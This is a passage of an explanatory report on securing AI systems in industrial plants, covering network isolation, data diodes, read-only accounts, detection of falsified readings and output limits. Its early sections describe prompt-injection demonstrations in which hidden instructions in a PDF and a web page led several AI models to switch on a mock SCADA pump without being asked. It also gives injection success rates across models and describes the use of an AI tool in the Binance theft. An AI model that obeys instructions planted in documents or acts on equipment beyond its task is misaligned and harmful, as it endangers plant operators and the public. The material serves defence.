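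### Hidden text and a mock SCADA system

The most direct industrial demonstrations come from veganmosfet, a pseudonymous security practitioner. *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (July 2025) describes connecting Claude Sonnet 4 to a mock-up of a Siemens SCADA system through a tool interface that could read and write values. The user asked Claude to summarize a PDF attached to an email, and the PDF contained an instruction invisible to human readers. Claude summarized the visible letter normally, then used the SCADA tool to switch on a pump.

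In the scenario, an engineer tired of approving requests had earlier chosen to accept all of them, so the software did not prompt for approval again. The tool interface had no bug.

In a follow-up that November, *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, veganmosfet hid instructions in a web page and tried them on six models. All six switched on the mock pump, even though the write tool's description included a warning that the tool controlled real industrial equipment. The same text worked on the four open-weight models, which had between 4 billion and 230 billion parameters. GPT-4o and GPT-5 needed different texts, and GPT-5 took the most effort. The test agent had no permission checks.

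One person ran these tests on a mock-up and reported successes without success rates. The tests involved no real PLC or interlock, either of which might have blocked the command. They are good evidence that hidden text can reach a SCADA tool through an assistant with write access, but they do not show how often an attacker would succeed at a real plant.

### Injection tests on newer models

The best models of late 2026 resist injection much better than most of the models in the industrial experiments. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* places attacks inside long office tasks and checks whether the attacker achieves a harmful result, such as stealing data or installing ransomware. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. The rate for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 33.3%. Progress is uneven, and attacks against Grok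 4.5 succeeded in 91.4% of cases. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest in showing that the risk remains.

Models from Chinese developers, several of which publish their models' weights, had rates of 30.5 to 51.4%. A plant that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't need a permanent connection to a vendor's cloud, but the model may be more likely to follow instructions hidden in a document.

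A low rate for each case is also less reassuring if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each of 30 documents had an independent 2.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be:

1 − 0.976³⁰ ≈ 52%

Attack attempts are not independent in practice. In February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 90% after 12. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so the setting can matter as much as the model.

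Tests can also give different impressions of the same model. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for giving too little prominence to results in which the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injection. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find new weaknesses, partly because its latest models had mastered the commonly used tests. In July 2026, veganmosfet could still divert Claude Fable 5 from a user's request, though it seemed more robust than Opus 4.8 (*The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*).

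None of these tests covers a plant's work orders or a freight company's customs forms. PromptArmor measures harmful actions, while the industrial models were weakest against false facts. A model that refuses to send confidential files to a stranger may still copy a false weight into a form, because that looks like a normal part of its task.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help steal about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) summarises Binance's account. In June an employee on the digital wallet team downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September another engineer downloaded malicious code during a fake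 job interview. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and the AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet engineers. Nine days later they began the theft from one of those computers, using credentials stolen from the other.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, says the only new element was the use of the victim's AI tool. He describes the other steps as conventional, including the misuse of an overly broad permission to deploy software. Neither account mentions injected text or explains exactly what the tool did. The attackers may have just used it as the first engineer could, so the theft is better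 evidence of the danger of excessive access than of prompt injection.

A maintenance assistant that can log in to every engineer's workstation would create an opportunity similar to that in a cryptocurrency theft, although an intruder attacking a plant also has to understand the physical process. An intruder on one workstation could use the assistant to reach the others, some of which may be able to replace a PLC's program. The assistant should have no more access than the person using it, and preferably only to the equipment in the current job.

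### Read-only access

Instructions hidden in a document cannot make an assistant switch on a pump if SCADA itself rejects write commands from the assistant's account. veganmosfet recommends both removing the assistant's write tools and disabling writes in SCADA, and calls these "hard guardrails". Telling the assistant in its prompt not to change anything is a soft guardrail, because the prompt is also text, which an injection can override. Removing the network link for writing also stops an intruder who has taken over the assistant's server from sending commands to SCADA.

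Read-only access does not prevent false reports or bad advice. In the log experiment, GPT-4o mini had no tools and still produced misleading summaries. An assistant can also leak what it reads if it can send data out. For example, injected text could make it email historian data to an attacker or request a web page whose address contains the data. Operators should restrict outgoing messages and web requests as well as commands to equipment.

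### Keeping untrusted text away from tools

Operators who want an agent to act on a document's contents can do so more safely by dividing the work between two models. In the pump example, the first model reads the contractor's report but has no tools. It fills in a form with a pump number, an inspection date and one of four condition codes. Ordinary software checks that every entry is in an allowed format and passes the form to an agent that can create work orders. The agent never receives the contractor's sentences, so a hidden command cannot reach it.

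This protection fails if the form has a comments box that the agent reads. The first model can still enter the wrong condition code, just as GPT-4o mini sometimes chose the wrong answer from a fixed set. The agent also misses details that do not fit the form, such as a technician's remark about an unusual noise, so a person may need to read those.

A simpler arrangement is to remove an agent's write tools for the rest of a session once it opens an outside document. Either arrangement would have kept the PDF in veganmosfet's scenario from starting the pump. Using separate assistants for email and SCADA would also have worked, and is probably the cheapest solution for a small utility.

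### Checking facts against a second source

Separating the tools does little against false facts. For these, Watson and colleagues recommend comparing information from several sources. Ordinary software can compare an invoice price with the purchase order, a declared weight with a weighbridge reading, and a contractor's description of a bearing with vibration data from the historian. The sources must be independent, because a second document from the same supplier could contain the same false figure.

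Software can also compare the model's output with the visible document. If an injected instruction changes a price of $11,040 to one cent, the visible offer may still show $11,040, and a simple search would find the discrepancy. The comparison does not help when the visible figure is false, but a supplier's lie of that kind could also deceive a human reader.

Some facts are hard to check against a second source. A customs broker may be unable to confirm a chemical's composition without a laboratory test, which is reasonable for hazardous cargo but not for every container. As with a ship's position, the comparison also has to tolerate small differences, so a small falsification can go undetected.

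### Human confirmation

A person who must approve each action can stop an injected command only if they read the request. Suppose an agent asks for approval 60 times a day and an injected command appears once in six months. The operator would see almost 11,000 legitimate requests for every malicious one and would probably start approving them out of habit. If the agent asked only about changes to equipment, perhaps twice a day, the operator would see about 360. The software should not offer an option to approve all future equipment changes.

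The approval request should show the exact command, the present and proposed values, and the documents the agent has read. Ordinary software has to generate it, because a model that has followed an injected instruction may also describe the action misleadingly. An operator who asked for a summary of a letter would probably notice a request to start a pump. A request to slow a pump by 10%, straight after a report about that pump, is much harder to judge. The operator would have to check the readings before approving it, and may not have time in a busy control room.

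## Removing network paths to and from AI systems

Network reduction means shrinking the attack surface by removing connections, services and permissions that a system does not need. It limits who can reach the model and what an intruder can do from there, but it does not make the model better at recognising false readings or ignoring hidden instructions. It also helps against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because an intruder cannot use a connection that has been removed.

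Three official guides describe how to do this. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC deals specifically with AI. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, led by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and published with ASD's ACSC (2026) on 15 January, covers OT connections of every kind. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) followed in April. Under zero trust, a network checks every request for access, even from users and machines already inside it. The guides agree on most points, but CISA contributed to all three, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

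### Measuring an attack surface

Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, define the attack surface of a piece of software as three sets:

- M, the functions that take in data from outside or send data out
- C, the channels, such as network connections, through which an outsider can call those functions
- I, the untrusted data items, which are stored files or records that the software shares with possible attackers

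They weight each item by the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort needed to gain access to it. The measure is three separate sums:

( Σ damage/effort over M, Σ damage/effort over C, Σ damage/effort over I )

The table applies the sum for functions to the AI server in the example plant, with invented scores.

| Function on the AI server | Damage | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
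| Remote management by the vendor | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Sending new pump speeds to SCADA | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Results page for office analysts | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Importing readings from the historian | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

The total is 5.5. Removing the function that sends pump speeds lowers it to 3.5. Then cutting the vendor's and the office's connections lowers it to 0.5, because outsiders can no longer call the management function or the results page, even if both are still installed. The remaining 0.5 comes from importing readings. The historian's records also stay in the sum for data items as long as an intruder could alter them.

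Manadhata and Wing prove that a system is open to every potential attack on a similar system, and to additional ones, if its attack surface contains all of the other's and more. This result is less useful than it sounds because they count any sequence of actions in which data enters or leaves the system as a potential attack, including ordinary use, and the proof does not cover how likely an attack is to succeed. Their practical evidence is modest. Most of the security patches they examined in open-source software reduced its measured attack surface. They also note that the Sasser, Zotob and Nachi worms did not affect some versions of Windows with reduced attack surfaces, but they call this evidence anecdotal.

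A total can also hide the most dangerous entry point. By this measure, a system with 1,000 entry points that each have a ratio of 1 scores worse than a system with one entry point that has a ratio of 999, although the second is intuitively more dangerous. Manadhata and Wing compare only similar systems, where they do not expect such extremes. In a plant, a link that can write to a PLC may well be that extreme, so engineers should assess it separately.

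Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network?*, proposes a simpler measure, the share of machine pairs that the network's rules forbid from communicating. With n machines and E permitted pairs:

S = 1 − E / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose the example plant's office network, buffer zone, SCADA, PLC and AI server are each one machine. They form 10 pairs, 5 of which are allowed to communicate, so S is 0.5. Removing the office's link to the AI server raises S to 0.6, and so does removing the AI server's link to SCADA. But of the three routes that led from the internet to the PLC after the plant bought the AI server, removing the office link leaves two and removing the SCADA link leaves one. If the AI server loses only its permission to write and still exchanges data with SCADA, S does not change. Dube acknowledges that the measure ignores direction, the type of access and routes through several machines.

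Dube's measure is better for tracking a large network over time. Testing 97 random pairs estimates S to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, in a network of any size. Random sampling is a poor way to find a forgotten modem, because a network of 1,000 machines has 499,500 pairs and a sample of 97 would include a particular link about once in 5,150 attempts. Dube also tests pairs by sending them traffic, and CISA warns that active scanning can knock older OT devices offline.

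### Finding links and switching off features

Operators first need a list of their devices and connections. CISA recommends building it mainly by passive monitoring, in which software receives a copy of the network's traffic and records which devices communicate. This does not disturb old controllers, but it misses connections that nobody uses during the recording, such as a contractor's modem. CISA also notes that automated tools may give only partial results in highly segmented networks. Staff therefore have to compare the list with purchase records and inspect equipment cabinets.

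NCSC adds that an unsecured radio link may not appear on any network diagram. A supplier may also have installed undocumented equipment as part of a ready-made system. NCSC advises operators to scan all their public internet addresses from outside, including those they think are unused, and to investigate every device they find.

NCSC wants a written business case for each connection, giving the connection's purpose and benefit, the harm a compromise could cause, any new dependence on outside services, and the senior person who accepts the risk. This requirement is a good test of the AI server's link to SCADA. If the model recommends a new pump speed twice a day, an operator can type it in within a minute, so the link saves very little work. If the model adjusts 200 pumps every few seconds, the operator has to decide whether the link's benefit justifies the risk.

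CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest that operators consider whether an established technology would meet the need before they buy AI. If a product comes with an AI feature that the plant does not need, an engineer should turn it off in the settings, block its connections at the firewall, and remove its accounts. Changing the setting alone is not enough because a later update could turn the feature back on. The engineer should then test that the device still does its main job. This test could reveal, for example, that a pump controller depends on its vendor's cloud before an internet failure stops it from working.

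### Zones and the links between them

Segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts the traffic between them. NCSC recommends the model in the industrial security standard IEC 62443, which puts equipment with similar security needs in the same zone and defines a controlled path, called a conduit, between zones that have to communicate. The firewall on each conduit should block all traffic except what is on a short list. In the example plant, the AI server would have its own zone, and the list might allow only readings from the historian to the server and results from the server to the buffer zone.

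Microsegmentation applies network segmentation to individual devices. For example, a sensor can be allowed to communicate with its controller but not with other devices in the zone. CISA also recommends separating control systems from safety systems, so that an intruder who controls the pumps cannot also switch off their emergency shutdown.

A shared password can undo much of the benefit of removing network paths. If staff use one account for their email and the plant's control system, an intruder who steals the password in the office might get through several barriers with it, and adding another firewall would help little. CISA therefore advises against connecting the systems that manage office and OT accounts.

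CISA calls segmentation one of the most effective controls in OT but warns that staff can misconfigure it or grant overly broad access. Segmentation rules need regular checks, because a temporary exception for a contractor can easily become permanent.

### Pushing data out of the plant

If the historian sends its readings to the AI server, the server needs no login that an intruder could misuse, and the firewall can refuse every connection attempt from the server's side. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer this push design because the AI system does not become a lasting path into OT. NCSC goes further and says all connections with OT should start from inside the OT network.

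An ordinary internet connection carries data both ways, even when it is opened from inside the plant. If the plant's software sends readings to a vendor's cloud and accepts new settings in the reply, the vendor, or someone who has taken over its cloud, can change what happens in the plant. The firewall would let those settings through because they arrive over a permitted outgoing connection.

The plant can also send less data. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest sending only the features or summaries that the model needs. A sensor that takes one reading a second produces 3,600 an hour. If the plant sends only the hourly average, minimum and maximum, a spy who intercepts them learns much less about the process. This works for slow changes, such as those in a tank's temperature, but a model that detects bearing damage may need the rapid vibrations that averaging removes.

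### Data diodes

A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in one direction only. A typical design has a light transmitter on the plant's side of an optical fibre and only a receiver on the other side. An intruder who takes over the receiving computer cannot send anything back. NCSC points out that a configuration mistake cannot restore two-way traffic, as it can with a firewall.

The diode is inconvenient for the plant because nothing can travel back through it. The receiver cannot report a lost message or request it again, so the sending software usually numbers its messages and may repeat them. The vendor cannot log in through the diode to make repairs, and the model's recommendations cannot return to the plant through it.

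NCSC stresses that a diode controls only the direction of data and does not check the content. It also advises against installing one diode in each direction and letting software on the trusted side process whatever arrives. This setup restores two-way communication, and the software may have flaws that a malicious message can exploit. An AI product that receives readings through one diode and returns commands through another would have this problem.

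### Passing data through a buffer zone

Brokered transfer puts an intermediary between two systems that would otherwise connect directly. NCSC recommends it for sharing a plant's historical data with the office:

1. The plant's historian sends its readings over a one-way link to a second historian in the buffer zone.
2. Office software logs in to the second historian and requests what it needs.
3. The firewall blocks all connections from the office to the plant.

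An AI system could also use the second historian. An intruder who altered that historian's records would feed the model false data, but the plant's original records would stay intact for comparison.

Model files and updates have to travel in the other direction. CISA recommends that a staging server in the buffer zone download updates for security software and pass them on, so that OT devices never contact the vendor directly. A plant could handle models the same way. The staging server would download the file and check its signature and format, and engineers would test the model before installing it. NCSC advises accepting only data with an expected structure and values at such boundaries. This check would stop a model file that contains program code, but not a correctly formatted model with a backdoor.

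### Read-only accounts and temporary vendor access

Some AI systems need to log in to SCADA, for example because old software cannot push its readings. The plant should then give the AI system its own read-only account. NCSC says that monitoring and analytics systems should not be able to control OT. CISA describes finer permissions that limit an account to reading or writing particular values in a PLC. For example, a maintenance model's account could read a pump's vibration and temperature but not its target pressure.

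Some old controllers cannot enforce such permissions because they accept commands from any machine that can reach them. A firewall with deep packet inspection can help by examining the content of each message, allowing requests to read a value and blocking commands to change one. The NCSC notes that encrypted messages have to be decrypted before they can be inspected, so an intruder who takes over the inspecting device may be able to read or change everything that passes through it.

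All three guides favour a single controlled entry point for vendors. The technician logs in to a jump host, a well-protected computer in the buffer zone, and works on the equipment from there. CISA recommends requiring a second form of authentication, such as a security key, and recording each session. It also describes just-in-time access, which opens the connection only for an agreed maintenance period. If the vendor of an AI server needs two hours a month, the connection is open for 24 hours a year, or about 0.3% of the time.

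That figure overstates the reduction in risk. An intruder who controls the technician's laptop can wait for the next session and use it to get in. Time limits work better against someone who steals a password and tries it at night. They also let the plant close one vendor's access without affecting the others.

### The example plant with fewer links

The example plant's AI server accepted logins from the vendor's cloud and from the office, and it could write to SCADA, so it added two routes to the PLC. The table shows what happens when the plant uses these methods to remove those routes, and what happens if a contractor later connects a modem to the AI server without telling anyone.

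| Arrangement | Routes from the internet to the PLC | Direct routes from the internet to the AI server | Routes to the PLC after someone adds a modem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI server as first installed | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Write link to SCADA removed | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Vendor and office links removed | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All three links removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the write link leaves one route to the PLC instead of three, and that route existed before the plant had AI. Removing the vendor and office links instead also leaves only that route, and it closes the AI server's two direct routes from the internet. But if the AI server can still write to SCADA, one unauthorised modem opens a new route to the PLC. The write link is therefore the most important one to remove. Removing the other two still matters, because an intruder on the AI server could change the model, steal it or give operators false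 advice.

The plant can keep most of the AI's benefits. The historian pushes readings to the AI server, which sends its results to a web page in the buffer zone for the analysts to read. The vendor delivers new models through the staging server. A technician who has to repair the AI server uses the jump host for two hours. During that time, the AI server is reachable from outside again, but it cannot reach the PLC.

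The plant loses automatic pump adjustments. If it needs them, a small program in the buffer zone could accept a single number from the AI server, reject anything outside 80 to 100% of normal speed, and hold the number until SCADA collects it. An attacker could then slow the pumps by up to 20%, but could not stop them or reprogram the PLC through this link. Engineers would have to check whether a 20% change is safe at that particular plant, including when all the pumps change at once.

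If each of the three routes gives attackers a 2% chance of reaching the PLC in a year, as assumed earlier, the overall chance is between 2% and 6%. Removing two of the routes lowers it to 2%.

False readings still reach the model through the historian. An intruder who uses the remaining route to enter SCADA could change a pump's vibration reading from 9 to 4 millimetres per second. The historian would store the 4 and push it to the AI server, and the model would report a healthy pump. A diode would not block the false number. Nor would it block a hidden instruction in a contractor's report, if the plant sends such reports to a language model. An operator who trusts the model's advice may then do what the intruder wanted, even though no network link leads from the model to the pump.

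### Models in the cloud, on site and on the device

The number of links a plant can remove depends partly on where the model runs. The table compares the three usual places.

| | Vendor's cloud | Server on site | Inside a sensor or controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside connections | Needed whenever the model runs | Needed only for updates and support | Often none, but some products require internet access |
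| Exposure of plant data | The vendor receives the data | Data can stay at the plant | Most data can stay on the device |
| Physical access | The cloud provider's staff | The plant's staff and contractors | Anyone who can reach the device |
| Updates | The vendor can update every customer at once | The plant chooses the time and tests first | Engineers may have to update many devices, some during outages |
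| Computing power | Large | Limited by the server the plant buys | Small, so only for simple models |
| Delay | Longest, and the service stops if the link fails | Short | Shortest |

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds, before any time for routing or calculation. That delay rules out a cloud model in a control loop with a 10-millisecond cycle, but it doesn't matter for a model that predicts a bearing failure 30 days ahead.

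A cloud model also makes the plant dependent on a service it does not control. NCSC asks operators to consider whether the failure of a business system could shut down an industrial process. A utility can lose the connection for a day without much trouble if it uses a cloud forecast only to plan next week's maintenance, but if its pumps take their target speeds from the cloud, it needs another source for those speeds as soon as the connection fails.

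On-site hosting is not always safer than cloud hosting. A small water utility may leave a model server unpatched for years, while a large cloud provider has a team that patches its machines. The utility may also give the vendor a permanent login because nobody on its staff can maintain the server, which restores one of the network links that on-site hosting was meant to remove. A model that runs on the device itself needs the fewest connections, but a thief can steal the device and study the model.

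A plant can have the vendor train the model in the cloud, on data that the plant pushes out, and then run the finished model on a server at the plant. Training suits the cloud because it needs far more computing power than running most predictive models and is rarely time-critical. The vendor still sees the training data, and the new model has to come back through a staging server, but nobody outside needs a live connection to the plant. For predictive maintenance this is probably the best compromise, provided the plant has someone who can maintain the server.

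### Tests of segmentation

Fewer network links should mean fewer successful attacks, but the effect has rarely been measured. *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025) examined real incidents and found that most attacks on OT began in office IT. It lists segmentation as a defence against 12 of the attackers' techniques. This supports putting a strong barrier between the office and plant networks, although the number of techniques does not indicate how often the barrier would stop an attack.

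Dube summarises several experiments on network segmentation. Bredesen and Mujeye simulated an attack on an undivided network and a segmented one, and found that firewalls between the zones reduced the intruder's movement from machine to machine. Osman and colleagues found that stronger segmentation led to fewer compromised devices in smart homes. Mujib and Sari tested microsegmentation in a data centre network and found that it added very little delay and lost no data. A data centre has faster equipment than most plants, so an engineer should repeat that test on the plant's own network before putting a firewall inside a control loop.

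*COHORT* (2026) describes a more careful way to test a defence. Software replays the same attack on an emulated network before and after a change, and calculates:

effectiveness = share of attack steps that succeed before − share that succeed after

If 40 of 50 attack steps succeeded before the change and 15 of 50 after it, the effectiveness would be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A negative result means the change helped the attacker. The method counts a change as successful only if legitimate connections still work. This condition is essential in a plant, where blocking all traffic would stop the attack but might also stop the industrial process.

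Unlike a replayed attack, Booz Allen's AI agents often found another way in when a firewall blocked them. Against such attackers, segmentation may help mainly by giving defenders more time and alerts, which are useful only if somebody is monitoring the network.

### Barriers that failed in Poland

The attacks on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 show how a boundary can fail. CERT Polska (2026), the national computer emergency response team, reports that they targeted 30 wind and solar installations and a large combined heat and power plant. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* also lists a manufacturing company and analyses two wipers, malware that destroys data.

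At the wind farms, every compromised substation had a FortiGate device that served as both the firewall and the remote users' entry point, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. An intruder who took it over would have controlled both. A separate jump host might have given the defenders another chance to stop the attack.

In August 2026 CERT Polska disclosed that the campaign had also hit a second heat and power plant. An investigation of more than three months found that the attackers had used a previously unseen route involving a private APN. A private APN is a separate gateway that a mobile operator provides for one customer's devices to keep their traffic off the public internet. An engineer could easily assume that equipment on such a network is isolated and omit the link when counting routes from the internet.

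These accounts do not mention attacks on AI, and they cannot show how many other sites avoided compromise because their barriers worked. The American incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence for removing links, because taking the PLCs off the public internet would have blocked the intruders' method. Nobody appears to have published a similar test or incident report about an AI server's network links in a working plant.

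### The case against isolation

The usual objection to isolation is that it delays security patches. A plant without an internet connection has to bring updates in by hand and may put this off for years, leaving old flaws throughout its systems for an intruder to exploit. A staging server removes much of the delay without giving each device its own connection. CISA advises operators to patch remote-access systems and other devices at the network's edge more often than the rest, since attackers reach those first. Patching a PLC may have to wait for a planned outage with or without an internet connection.

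Isolation can also make intruders harder to detect. CISA notes that most software for detecting attacks on individual computers relies on the vendor's servers, which an isolated plant cannot contact. The plant can instead send its logs to a monitoring centre, through a diode if necessary. NCSC adds that such a diode can stay in use when an operator disconnects the rest of a site during an attack. But the centre cannot respond remotely, so staff at the plant have to carry out any response, and a small utility may have nobody on site at night.

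People who cannot send a file over the network tend to carry it on a USB drive, and CISA calls removable media a significant route for attackers in isolated systems. Model files add to the risk because they are large, need regular replacement and may contain code. A plant can require signed files, scan every drive on a separate computer and record who brought it in. A complete air gap is not always the best choice, because a staging server with a narrow, well-monitored connection may be safer than relying on many USB drives.

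An engineer who has to wait two days for permission to give a vendor access may plug in a mobile modem instead, creating an unguarded link that appears in no inventory. CISA warns that temporary access has to be granted quickly enough to prevent this. It also recommends emergency accounts for situations in which normal access controls could endanger people, and NCSC wants any use of these accounts to trigger the highest level of alarm. Operators should measure how long approvals take, because a strict rule that staff routinely bypass may leave a plant with more links than a looser rule they follow.

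CISA also advises against buying equipment that relies on an air gap for its security, because an intruder who crosses the gap faces no other defenses. This is a good reason to have passwords, monitoring and separate safety systems inside the plant, but it does not justify keeping a connection that has no use.

Cost is a better reason to keep some network links. A utility with 40 remote pumping stations cannot send a technician to each one whenever a setting needs to change, and a slow response to a burst pipe can do harm. The utility could keep remote control of the pumps through a single secured gateway and still refuse the AI vendor a permanent login. A utility with little money should first take its PLCs off the public internet, then remove any AI system's permission to write to SCADA. Both changes cost much less than installing a data diode at every station.

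## Detecting an attack and operating without the AI

A model can still receive false readings after its network links are removed, so operators also need to notice when its output is wrong and be able to run the process without it. Most of a model's errors will not come from an attack, which makes the few that do hard to recognise.

### Why an attack can look like an ordinary fault

A model that monitors a pump could receive the same lower vibration readings for four different reasons. The sensor may have come loose, or its calibration may have shifted slowly, which engineers call sensor drift. The utility may have fitted new bearings, so the pump vibrates less than it did when the model was trained. Or an intruder may be lowering the readings to hide damage.

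An attacker can also make an attack look like an everyday event. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, designed nine simulated attacks, several of which do this. One makes a sensor drift and occasionally drop out, and another makes a sensor gradually less precise. A third makes small, infrequent changes to target values, of the kind an operator might make. At the two mildest of four severity levels, the false values stay within each sensor's permitted range, so they do not trigger alarms with fixed limits.

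Blakely tried 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real sodium thermal-hydraulic facility, and set each one to flag no more than about 0.1% of normal data. On the simulator, at the second severity level, the older statistical methods had a detection rate of 1.00 on six of the seven attacks that could run there. The neural detectors reached 0.89 or better on only two. On the real facility's data, the rates fell unevenly, and the neural detectors did worst. The detectors ranked similarly on both, so a simulator can help an operator choose a detector, but the operator has to set its alarm threshold on data from the plant. Blakely added the attacks to existing recordings and did not tune them to evade any particular detector, so a skilled attacker might be harder to detect.

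Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks* that in weak sunlight, a fault between two lines of a solar array may draw too little current to melt its fuse. A strange reading from equipment with an intact fuse is therefore poor evidence of sabotage. They also warn that a wrong diagnosis harms the recovery. If a utility mistakes an attack for a fault and replaces a working vibration sensor, the intruder is still in the network and can falsify the new sensor's readings.

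### Signals that help to separate the causes

No single signal distinguishes an attack from a fault, but several together can rule out some causes. The table shows the usual pattern of signals for each cause.

| Cause | Model's inputs | Independent instrument | Model file | Access logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing sensor | One reading drifts, freezes or becomes noisy | Disagrees with that sensor | Unchanged | Nothing unusual |
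| Real change in the process | Related readings change together | Agrees with the plant's sensors | Unchanged | Nothing unusual, and a work order may explain it |
| Falsified readings | May resemble either of the above | Disagrees, unless the attacker controls it too | Unchanged | May show an unexpected login to a PLC or gateway |
| Poisoned training data | Often normal by now | Agrees | Changed by an approved retraining | May show an old edit to the historian |
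| Replaced model | Normal | Agrees | Changed without approval | May show an unexpected upload |

**Input statistics** show how recent readings differ from the data the model learned from. Useful statistics include each sensor's average and spread, and the correlation between related sensors. Spread can reveal a frozen sensor, whose readings don't vary, or a loose one, whose readings often vary too much. The comparison should cover months as well as days to catch gradual falsification. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that methods such as PCA have no memory of earlier readings, which makes gradual false data harder to catch when it resembles slow sensor drift.

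How to fix a detector that misses an attack depends on why it missed it. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) distinguishes three possible causes: the detector's model of normal operation is out of date, the attack barely differs from normal data, or the scoring and alarm threshold use the evidence poorly. Retraining may fix an outdated model, but it will do little to reveal an attack that barely differs from normal data. In that case, the plant may need another sensor.

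**Independent instruments** let staff check the model's inputs. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training operators to compare AI output with readings from other sensors, such as vibration, temperature or voltage, and with what they can observe themselves. For example, a technician can check a pump with a handheld vibration meter in a few minutes. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, points out that a check gives no independent assurance if it uses the same falsified data as the AI.

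Records from different parts of the network can also disagree. In two of the four attack scenarios in *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026), the supervisory records look normal while records from the control level contain the attacker's values, so an investigator who checked only the historian would find nothing wrong. In *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025), Xue, Shen and colleagues place one detector beside the controller and another beside the plant. They prove that, under their assumptions, the detectors' combined response can distinguish faults from attacks, but they have tested the method only in simulation.

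Software can easily check a model file for changes by comparing its checksum, a short value that changes if anybody alters the file, with the one staff recorded when they approved the model. The check should include the alarm threshold and the values used to scale the inputs, since changing either can disable a detector without altering its weights. Staff can also send the running model a few stored readings every day and confirm that its outputs stay the same. This may expose tampering with the serving software, which the model file's checksum doesn't cover. A vendor's automatic update would also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch alone does not prove an attack.

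**Access logs** help identify who made a change. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the AI system's inputs and outputs and giving it an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. Staff can then tell whether a new pump speed came from the AI's account or from an engineer's. The logs should go to a separate computer, because an intruder who controls the AI server can delete any logs stored on it. Even complete logs may show only a legitimate user name if the intruder stole a password.

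Ahsan and colleagues combine logs with physical measurements to find the cause of a failure. Their method traces how a measured value passes through the control software and becomes a command, then compares that path with the events recorded during the failure. They tried it in five case studies and used one to explore how the method could identify the wrong cause. Analysts in the industry already combine the two kinds of evidence by hand, which takes a lot of time.

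### Why most alarms can be false

In the earlier water-plant example, most alarms were false because attacks were rare. A lower false-positive rate does not necessarily solve this problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a utility has 50 pumping stations and its detector classifies each one once a day, or 18,250 station-days a year. An attacker interferes on two of those station-days. The detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of normal station-days.

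| | Station-days | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Under attack | 2 | 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 |
| Normal | 18,248 | 18,248 × 0.005 ≈ 91.2 |
| Total | 18,250 | 93.0 |

The share of alarms that are real is:

1.8 / 93.0 ≈ 1.9%

The detector correctly classifies 99.5% of normal days, but about 98% of its alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be real, the utility would have to cut the false-positive rate from 0.5% to about 0.01% without missing more attacks.

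A second check helps more. Suppose a separate instrument confirms 80% of the attacks that the detector catches but only 5% of its false alarms. That leaves 1.44 real alarms and about 4.6 false ones, so 24% of the confirmed alarms are real. However, the two checks together catch only 72% of attacks, so the utility should use the second check to decide which alarms are urgent and still look into the others.

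This calculation assumes that the two checks are rarely wrong at the same time. A cold spell that disturbs both instruments would produce more confirmed false alarms. If the attacker can falsify the readings from both instruments, the second check may confirm none of the attacks, and staff could then dismiss a real alarm.

### Limits on what the AI can do

A plant can limit the damage from a wrong output without knowing why it is wrong. The small program that accepts only pump speeds between 80 and 100% of normal does this. It could also limit how fast the speed changes. If the limit were one percentage point a minute, an attacker would need at least 20 minutes to slow a pump from 100 to 80%, which would give an operator some time to notice.

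Limits on individual values leave other gaps. An attacker could swing the speed between 80 and 100% all day and wear out the pump, so the program should also limit the number of changes. If the AI server controls 20 pumps, slowing them all by 20% reduces their total speed as much as switching off four of them, so the plant may need a limit on the total. The program should also discard an instruction after a few minutes if the AI server stops sending new ones, because otherwise the pumps might stay at the last speed it set while demand rises.

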